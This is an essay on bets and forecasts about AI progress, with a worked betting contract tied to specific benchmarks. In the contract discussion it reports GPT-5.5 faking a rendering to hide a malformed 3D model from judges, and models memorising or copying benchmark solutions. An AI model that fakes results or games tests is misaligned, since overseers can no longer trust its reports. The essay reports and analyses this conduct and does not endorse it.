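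Musk's claim is one of the four that AI Forecast Ledger grades as missed. Another is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes Hinton's advice fairly clearly, but it doesn't show how well software reads scans, since employers may need more radiologists even if software does part of the job better.

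### A crash that would have had to be enormous

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen bet Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen pays $5,000 if it does not, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if it does, so Ellen has a positive expected return if the probability of a crash is above 16.7%. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen put his chance of winning at about 25%, which implies an expected gain of $2,500. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at 4%, which implies an expected gain of $3,800 for Abramovitch. Ellen soon lowered his estimate to one in eight, which implies an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet.

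A crash means that at least two of three companies fall below a revenue threshold:

| Company | Threshold | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | $0.4 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Nvidia, data centres only | $8.5 billion in any quarter | $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 |

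The bet formally runs until the end of December 2026, but Ellen can no longer win it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed their thresholds for 2025 and 2026, and Nvidia alone would not be enough. Abramovitch asked for payment early in 2026.

These figures do not refute everything Ellen believed. He expected a crash by 2029 and thought investment would probably fall while customers kept paying for subscriptions. The bet's criteria use revenue because the two men could not agree on how to measure investment. Ellen worried that Anthropic would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless it had no choice, and Abramovitch did not want interest rates or tariffs to decide the bet. The fall in technology shares in October 2026 therefore did not count towards the criteria.

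Ellen might also have lost a bet based on investment. One criterion he wanted was an Anthropic valuation below $30 billion, and the company raised $81.3 billion from its share sale alone. But the thresholds became too low to be useful surprisingly fast. By mid-2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue could have fallen by 90% without meeting its criterion. A threshold set as a percentage below the previous peak would have risen with revenue.

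### How far selection explains the pattern

Optimists can win a bet on the day AI passes a test, while sceptics usually have to wait for the deadline. Suppose 100 bets were made in 2022 on events that might happen by 2030, and half of the events happen, at a steady rate over the eight years. In 2026, optimists will have won 25 bets and sceptics none, even though each side will end up winning 50. Helm-Burger's bet fits this pattern, since its deadline was 2030 and his opponents conceded in 2023.

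The deadlines for the images and the Olympiad have passed, so timing cannot explain those results. The choice of subject may explain part of them. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's he most disagreed with, which made it more likely that they would bet on one of Christiano's mistakes. Yudkowsky had also named claims he doubted more than Christiano did, such as world output doubling within four years before AI ends the world, but they found no satisfactory way to settle those. Tests with a score and an early date are convenient to bet on, and they are also where AI has improved fastest.

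Optimists sometimes passed up bets they could have won, so those wins are missing from the record. Barnett was surprised that so few people took his offer, given how weak the benchmarks were. Some readers declined because they expected money to be of little use if they won.

People who had not bet also underestimated progress in mathematics. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the median forecast for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that the best score on MATH would be 30% by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. So the optimists' wins were not due only to a lucky choice of opponents. But Ajeya Cotra was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark in her survey for 2025.

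The wins also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because most of them resulted from better language models. The failed predictions are a selected sample too, because bold claims by famous people attract attention. The one success on AI Forecast Ledger's list was the Olympiad gold, and Yudkowsky had given even that a probability of only "at least 16%".

Musk's missed date is weak evidence of a stall, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2032 would also have bet against 2025. The likelihood ratio between those two views is therefore close to 1. The benchmark results count more strongly against sceptics who had said that networks could not do those tasks than against someone like Barnett, who lost his bet over tests he had not examined closely and still expected the effects on the economy to take decades.

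## Bets and forecasts still open

Musk does not appear to have accepted Marcus's $10 million offer, but on 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage published a much smaller bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, who expected rapid progress, had left OpenAI that October after six years there, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

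In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 90.9%. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The warning is sound, since his side of the bet would suit anyone who gave AI less than a 90.9% chance.

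Other forecasters were much less confident than Brundage that he would win. A week after the announcement, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss is $16,260 (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000).

Neither man can gain or lose money from the outcome, however, because both promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens. The winner only decides where the $22,000 goes. Brundage risks being publicly wrong and sending $20,000 to a charity he might not have chosen. The 90.9% is therefore a weaker sign of his real belief than it would be if his own money depended on the outcome.

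A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it yet. The panel may take months and consult anyone it likes. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Marcus's comments in September 2026 were about whether AI had done the ten tasks, but the judges could find a task feasible even if nobody has tried it. On 3 September he said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he acknowledged that Astra might meet one or two.

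| Task | Closest evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No public test on these terms | Untested |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | Models can take in a whole novel at once | Plausible but untested |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts | Models still make confident errors | Unproven |
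| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Portal | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No public test on these terms | Unproven |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, for expert users | Unproven |
| Write a book of Pulitzer Prize standard | AI falls short on easier literary tasks | Not met |
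| Write a screenplay of Oscar standard | AI falls short on easier film tasks | Not met |
| Make a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize standard | OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof | Disputable |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Close |

### How near each task is

Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as things one might expect ordinary adults to do. The tasks about films and novels lack evidence mainly because nobody has had much reason to run the tests. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, which fits easily into a million-token context. The judges could give a model a book on the day it is published and have readers mark the model's answers, for far less than $1 million. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about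 a novel before 2030. "Reliably" is the hard part, and the terms set no limit on how many mistakes a system may make.

Obituaries and legal briefs have a stricter condition, because a single invented fact or case means failure. A harness can look up every case in a legal database and reject those that don't exist. Checking that a real case supports the argument is harder. Checking the details of a private person's life is harder still, since they may appear in only one old newspaper. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists confident wrong answers among current models' remaining weaknesses.

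Brundage has a better chance with video games. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those are simple. Its other well-known success was at Portal, which came out in 2007, so its training data probably included solutions. The task covers almost any new game. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take much longer than many of his colleagues do, but he predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

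The programming task differs from Anthropic's daily work because its user is not an expert, while Anthropic's engineers can describe a program precisely and notice when it goes wrong. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus recognised important progress in programming but saw no evidence that Astra was generally capable. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. The task can fail even with a very low error rate. If bugs occur at random and average one per 10,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has only a 37% chance of containing none.

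Mathematically proving that a program is correct could help. The podcaster Liron Shapira lists an announcement that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had formally verified the code behind the protocol of Signal, a secure messaging service. But such a proof shows only that code matches a precise specification. A non-expert's description would leave gaps, so the program could satisfy its specification and still do something the user did not want.

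The best evidence on the book and the screenplay comes from easier tasks. In Cotra's August review, *Hurtling through 2026*, both AI models that helped with the grading agreed that AI had clearly not managed to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text game or visual novel as good as admired ones. A system that can't yet write a very good text game probably can't write a prize-winning novel. However, prize juries disagree about quality too, and the judges will have to rely on their own taste.

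In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which might satisfy the discovery task. The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, but independent mathematicians still have to examine it. If the proof is correct, the judges will need to decide whether solving a famous problem counts as a paradigm shift in science, and they will need to know how much people helped.

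### Converting proofs

The task on converting proofs has progressed furthest, partly because the two men made it easier. It originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the structure of the challenge and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. The parties then agreed that an AI must convert all of 20 papers from different areas. The papers may use only theorems and definitions that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader could trace back to those libraries within a limited number of extra pages. The announcement leaves the page limit to be decided.

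Shapira describes Anthropic's announcement of a much larger conversion, in which Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof draws on an enormous amount of earlier mathematics, so formalising it was probably harder than formalising a typical paper that the amended terms allow. But Anthropic chose the theorem, so this one success is weak evidence of whether Claude would fail on one paper in 20 that somebody else chose.

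| Chance of converting one paper | Chance of converting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

These figures assume independent attempts. A model can do better in practice because Lean checks each proof, so the model can keep trying until the budget runs out. If the judges treat all 20 papers as one task, $1 million allows $50,000 of computing per paper. For a proof as long as the Fermat proof, the whole $1 million would come to less than 8 cents a line.

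In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its own model, many with Lean proofs. The release is less relevant to the bet than it looks, because the bet requires a system to understand arguments that people wrote for other people, including steps they left out because a specialist would find them obvious.

The judges would also need to be careful about relying on software approval. Shapira links to a report of a bug that let Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, accept a proof of a false statement. The judges could use a corrected version or a second checker. They would still need mathematicians to confirm that each formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, because a kernel can't check this.

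### What Brundage needs

Brundage can afford to fail only two tasks, and three of the ten demand a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery. So even if AI manages all seven others, it must also manage at least one of these. Suppose the seven are certain and each of the three has a probability b, independently. He wins with probability

1 − (1 − b)³,

which reaches 90.9% only when b is 55%. With a 95% chance on each of the seven and 50% on each of the three, he would win about 74% of the time, which still isn't enough to justify the odds. If the judges' standards were lenient or strict across the board, the tasks would tend to succeed or fail together, and the numbers would change. But it is hard to reach 90.9% without great confidence in AI's literary or scientific achievements.

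Marcus is therefore the favourite. A Brundage win would be strong evidence that the method has not stalled, but a narrow loss would not show that it has. An AI that did seven of the tasks perfectly and wrote only competent novels would lose Brundage the bet, yet it might do most people's cognitive work. A reader commenting on the announcement similarly suggested that the book, the screenplay and the discovery go beyond what AGI requires.

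### An older bet and two offers without takers

An older bet is also still open. In 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000 for charity. Under their rules, three judges interview the machine and three people for two hours each, and Kurzweil still needs somebody to organise such a test. Mollick's example of a pass, GPT-4.5, was tested in conversations of about five minutes, which give a judge far less time to notice a contradiction or a missing memory.

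Kurzweil and Kapor agreed to terms, but Musk ignored an offer from Marcus in 2022. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) explain in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that Musk had said AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus offered $100,000 against this, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and others raised the total to $500,000. Musk would have won if AI had managed three of five tasks. Four of these later appeared in the bet with Brundage, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

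Musk might have done well to accept Marcus's bet. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, apparently referring to this list. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet. Musk's two extra years explain some of the gap, but the odds differ mainly because Musk could have won with films, novels and proofs, while Brundage also needs work of prize-winning quality.

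Samo Burja, an analyst, said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI in 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger, who also took the 2030 side of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, offered to stake $1,000 against Burja's $100 that AGI would come within five years. Helm-Burger's break-even probability was again 90.9%. No acceptance appears under the post.

Helm-Burger proposed to settle the bet using Metaculus' stronger question on AGI. In July 2026 that question had a median date of October 2032, so forecasters would have given him less than an even chance. Winning the bet would not have shown that the present method is enough, because he agreed with Burja that AGI needs fundamental advances beyond present language models. He expected the models to help scientists find those advances, and thought neuroscience already held useful ideas that nobody had tested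 at scale.

### The AI Futures Project moves back to 2027

The forecasters who published the most detailed early timeline have since moved their dates later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates had been somewhat later. By January 2026, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Kokotajlo's team expected autonomous programming by AI in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

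Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasts became slightly shorter in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had started to estimate progress from how much AI speeds up programmers, because they doubted that any particular time horizon on METR's tasks would mark the end of human programming. Their milestone was an Automated Coder, which exists when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

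METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds within days of its publication in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now use two further milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters on the team think this will probably happen in 2027.
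- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35 to 65% chance before 2028.

Their dates for the AI researcher assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and thezvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying he had moved his median from about 2030 to 2027.

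The team takes METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and attributes a factor of 1.7 to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. Keeping only the simulated futures that agree with the new figure gives a median date of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations give later dates. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.

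The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on information from one company. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speedup of 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be a factor of 1.3^0.8 = 1.23, far less than 1.7. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The forecasters admit that they could not draw strong conclusions about where their model had failed.

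Thezvi's own estimate for 2027 is somewhat under 50%. He thinks shorter forecasts are right but some people are overreacting. He says people who had followed the companies' statements should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel invited Kokotajlo and Erdil to discuss the question on his podcast in late November. He writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that he had expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot. Their main disagreement was over whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

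Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly about a software-only singularity, in which the supply of chips stays fixed but better AI finds ways to use those chips far more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better AI. Erdil imagines ten years of progress in about six months if the loop continues long enough. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds to full automation of AI research in 2027, and expects a large acceleration afterwards. He thinks that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Whitfill and colleagues' model of algorithmic progress would support Erdil's view if experiments need more chips, but it leaves out the AI labour that Kokotajlo's argument depends on.

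Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier podcast, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil now seems close to Barnett's old position, though full automation and substantial growth are different milestones.

### Founders, crowds and surveys

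Demis Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come in two to three years, which Tom's Guide takes to mean 2028 or 2029. He still considers continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning unsolved. He has admitted that he sometimes uses urgent language to get governments and economists to pay attention, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, has for years given a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

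Christiano, who had underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad, now expects very fast progress. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will arrive within a year. Thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of systems much better than humans at almost everything. Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field (The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

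Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Respondents answered in April and May, before most of the year's strongest results.

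| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 by about November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | More competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | More competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
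| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotic skill | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
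| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the approaches of the time would produce AGI. The question was about the method rather than the date, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Legg and Hassabis. Someone can agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2029 if they think researchers will soon find a new method, which Hassabis thinks may be necessary.

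### Which differences are worth betting on

Metaculus' two median dates are four years apart mostly because the questions use different definitions, so two people who accept both medians have no disagreement to bet on. The stronger question requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, while the weaker one requires only passing exams, holding a conversation and playing an old video game.

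Comparing median dates can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Erdil's median is 2040 and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every expert before 2029. They are at least 30 percentage points apart on that event. If Kokotajlo put in 35% of a pot and Erdil 65%, each would expect to gain at least 15% of the pot, based on their stated figures. That gap is wide enough for a two-year bet, though Kokotajlo might want the money in advance, as Colbourn did in a bet that also runs to the end of 2027.

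The chance of a deliberate slowdown could shrink this gap. Kokotajlo's warning applies unless the companies slow down substantially. Suppose both men's figures assume no slowdown, and both see a 30% chance of one long enough to prevent the event before 2029. Kokotajlo's 50% then becomes 35%, Erdil's 20% becomes 14%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 21. They could preserve the original gap by agreeing to cancel the bet after a slowdown, but they would need to define a slowdown.

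Differing definitions can't explain the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat the very best experts before 2028, while the panel's median date for AI that beats only strong professionals is more than 20 years later. A panel member who gives the project's event a 5% chance could therefore bet against someone whose estimate is at least 30 points higher, and the result would be known in little more than a year. But the panel answered before METR's report, so its members may have changed their minds since.

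Thezvi and the AI Futures Project disagree too little about the Superhuman AI Researcher to justify a bet. If he means 40% and they mean 55%, the gap is 15 points, and a dispute over the wording could easily cost as much as the expected gain. Outsiders also could not tell whether the event had happened, because it depends on which of two research teams a company would prefer, and a company is unlikely to test that by firing all its researchers.

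## Writing a bet today, with a worked contract

The example contract below sets out terms for a bet on those forecasts. The imaginary believer and sceptic from the earlier calculations sign it on 15 December 2026. The believer gives continued progress a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. All their probabilities are illustrative.

### Three events

> Clause 1. A stall means progress from deep learning with RL flattens during 2027 and stays flat until somebody finds a new idea. The parties make a separate bet on each of three events:
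>
> A. By 31 December 2027, an AI system reaches an automation rate of at least 50% on the Remote Labor Index, as judged by people.
>
> B. By 31 December 2028, an AI system scores at least 0.50 on both average gain and average reward on Task Suite 1.0 of Continual Learning Bench.
>
> C. By 31 December 2029, a robot loads an ordinary dishwasher, runs it and stacks the clean dishes in a cabinet, taking less than 120% of the average human handling time. Trials must cover at least 300 complete cycles of at least ten dishes, starting from natural arrangements. Fewer than 1% of cycles may include an error likely to break a dish.
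>
> For A and B, the source of record is the public leaderboard 30 days after the deadline. For C, it is a public report of trials that somebody independent of the developer watched.

The definition of a stall needs a year. Without one, the sceptic could lose all three bets and still say the stall will come in 2032, which is too late for these events to test.

Event A covers work that no program can score. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

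The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. That is a rise of 2.0 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), in about nine months. If the log-odds rose half as fast from then on, the rate would reach about 56% by the end of 2027, so the threshold could be met even if progress slowed considerably.

The contract requires human judges because an AI judge was too lenient. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of its malformed 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. Even a high score from human judges would be limited evidence. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks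 are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do whole jobs.

Event B tests learning on the job. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give a system a series of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. They compare its reward with what the same system earns when it starts every problem afresh:

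gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

A system that earns 0.4 out of 1.0 without experience and 0.7 with it has a gain of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The benchmark also has a reward score, which measures results against a fixed reference, GPT-5.4 without memory. The contract requires both numbers because a system that starts very badly can have a high gain and still do poor work. A high reward score isn't enough either, since a system can get one by memorising the problems in training and gain little from experience.

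On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* showed a best average gain of 0.241 and a best average reward of 0.196. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved both just by keeping earlier problems in its context. The benchmark's paper had reported 0.254 and 0.223 for the same system, which is a good reason for a bet to name its source and the date on which the score will be read.

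Two other tests were less suitable. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five work assignments, and its best system completed all five in 23.3% of the series. But a sufficiently skilled model could complete every series without learning anything from it. The other test, from Epoch AI, has models practise an obscure board game. In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement over 30 playthroughs. By October, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that, in one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Epoch AI no longer publishes these learning scores routinely, so a bet can't rely on them.

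Event C adapts a milestone from Barnett and Besiroglu. Their terms also required an error rate below 1%, but set no number of trials. A robot that makes an error in one cycle out of ten has a 35% chance of completing ten perfect cycles, so a short video is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a robot must complete 300 cycles with at most two errors, one with a true error rate of 2% has a 6% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 0.5% has an 81% chance. Barnett and Besiroglu would have settled disputes by asking the first author of the paper or video whether the robot qualified. That person would have an interest in saying yes, so here independent judges decide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, though self-driving cars are a notable exception.

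### Stakes and changes in belief

The parties agree on how likely each event is under each view. Each party then weights those likelihoods by their confidence in each view to get their own probability for the event. For event A, the believer, who is 90% confident in their own view, gets 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 55.5%. The parties set the stakes to match a probability near the midpoint between their two.

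| | A: freelance work | B: learning | C: dishwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if progress continues | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Probability if the method stalls | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Believer's probability | 55.5% | 70% | 53% |
| Sceptic's probability | 24% | 35% | 39% |
| Believer's stake | $1,600 | $2,100 | $920 |
| Sceptic's stake | $2,400 | $1,900 | $1,080 |
| Odds for the believer | 1.50:1 | 0.90:1 | 1.17:1 |
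| Break-even probability | 40% | 52.5% | 46% |
| Believer's expected gain | $620 | $700 | $140 |
| Sceptic's expected gain | $640 | $700 | $140 |

Event C is worth much less to both parties because a dishwashing robot would be only moderately surprising after a stall. If they want a shorter contract, they should drop C first.

The parties also record in advance how each result should change their belief in a stall:

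| Result | Believer, 10% before | Sceptic, 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 3% | 50% |
| A does not happen | 19% | 89% |
| B happens | 4% | 57% |
| B does not happen | 25% | 92% |
| C happens | 7% | 72% |
| C does not happen | 14% | 85% |
| All three happen | 0.6% | 17.5% |
| None happens | 51% | 97% |

The last two rows overstate the evidence somewhat, because the same language models could contribute to all three events. Even so, if none of the events happened, the believer would still put the chance of continued progress at nearly 50%.

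### Which systems count

> Clause 2. A system counts if neural networks make its decisions during a run and a training program set their weights by reducing errors or raising rewards. The networks may use publicly available tools and any code they write themselves. If people wrote code specially for the test, the system must also reach the threshold without that code. For event C, ordinary motor control and safety software counts as a tool. A system with secret methods counts unless public evidence shows it breaks this clause. If only systems that do not count reach a threshold, the sceptic wins that event.

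In 2018, Shpitser asked why deep learning should get all the credit for a larger algorithm. Nobody can divide credit precisely, but an engineer can remove a component and run the test again. Some borderline cases:

| System | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A language model that writes and runs its own planner | Yes |
| A model that uses search, saved notes and drawing software | Yes |
| Two language models, one of which criticises the other's work | Yes |
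| A robot with a planner that engineers wrote for dishwashers | Only if it also passes without the planner |
| A commercial model whose maker does not explain its training | Yes, unless public evidence shows otherwise |

The secrecy rule favours the believer, but the opposite rule would exclude nearly every leading model. The clause also lets the believer win event B with a new algorithm for updating weights, which the sceptic might reasonably call a new idea. A sceptic who objects should ask for better odds, because outsiders often can't tell what a laboratory has changed.

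Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* instead defines learning by its mechanism, requiring a leading model to store new information in its weights. Text in its context doesn't count. Traders gave this a 57% chance in May 2026. A company could offer such a feature even if its models learned badly, so event B measures the improvement, by any mechanism that clause 2 permits.

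### Harness and budget

> Clause 3. The harness must be publicly available and the same for every task in a test. AI costs may average at most $200 per project for event A and $200 per pass through all six tasks for event B. Nobody may help during a run. If the source of record has not tested a leading model, either party may pay for a test under the same rules before the deadline.

Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, so the harness alone can decide a bet. The Remote Labor Index first allowed $30 per project. By July 2026 it allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and used a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Some of the rise to 15.8% may therefore come from these changes rather than from better models. The $200 limit for event A equals the median price of the human work.

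The clause includes its last sentence because leaderboards can fall out of date. In late November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for event B listed nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7, although the same site gave scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on another test. The most expensive listed system cost $63 per pass, so a party could afford five passes and a comparison without memory. For event A, the party would need Scale Labs to cooperate, because it keeps 230 of the projects private.

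### Faulty tests and changed rules

> Clause 4. The parties use each test as it stands on 15 December 2026. If a test's publisher or an independent audit finds that more than 5% of the tasks are faulty, or that a model saw them in training, the judges recalculate the score from the sound tasks. They cancel the event if they lack the data to do this, if fewer than half the tasks remain, or if the threshold proves impossible to reach. No other test automatically replaces the original.

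SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty test can spoil a forecast. It has 500 problems from real software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model has solved them. On 30 December 2025, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that a model would score over 90% on the benchmark by the end of August 2026.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. Some tests, for example, required a function name that was not in the task description. At most 418 of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore sound. A score above 90% takes at least 451 successes, so a model would have to solve at least 33 faulty problems, perhaps from memory. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 that OpenAI considered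 almost impossible, and all the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. A contract that automatically adopted the recommended replacement would have switched from one faulty test to another.

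A simple correction factor would not have helped either, because some tests rejected correct programs and others accepted incomplete ones. Human reviewers considered 249 of the Pro tasks broken, which leaves 482. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

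The rule on impossible thresholds matters most for event B. Even a perfect learner has to explore the database at first, and each query lowers its reward, so the highest achievable gain may be well below 1. If it is below 0.50, the sceptic shouldn't win just because the threshold was set too high.

Publishers also change tests that work properly. In September 2026, Epoch AI banned one card from its board game after GPT-6 Astra used it to avoid much of the strategy. Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts. The card was legal, and the best human player had used it too. If two people had bet against each other on whether Astra would get a perfect score, each could have claimed to win by citing a different version of the game.

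Small corrections can also matter. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the top July score on the Remote Labor Index as 16.1% rather than 15.8%. With a threshold of 16%, the outcome of the bet would have depended on the date the score was read.

### Runs that cheat

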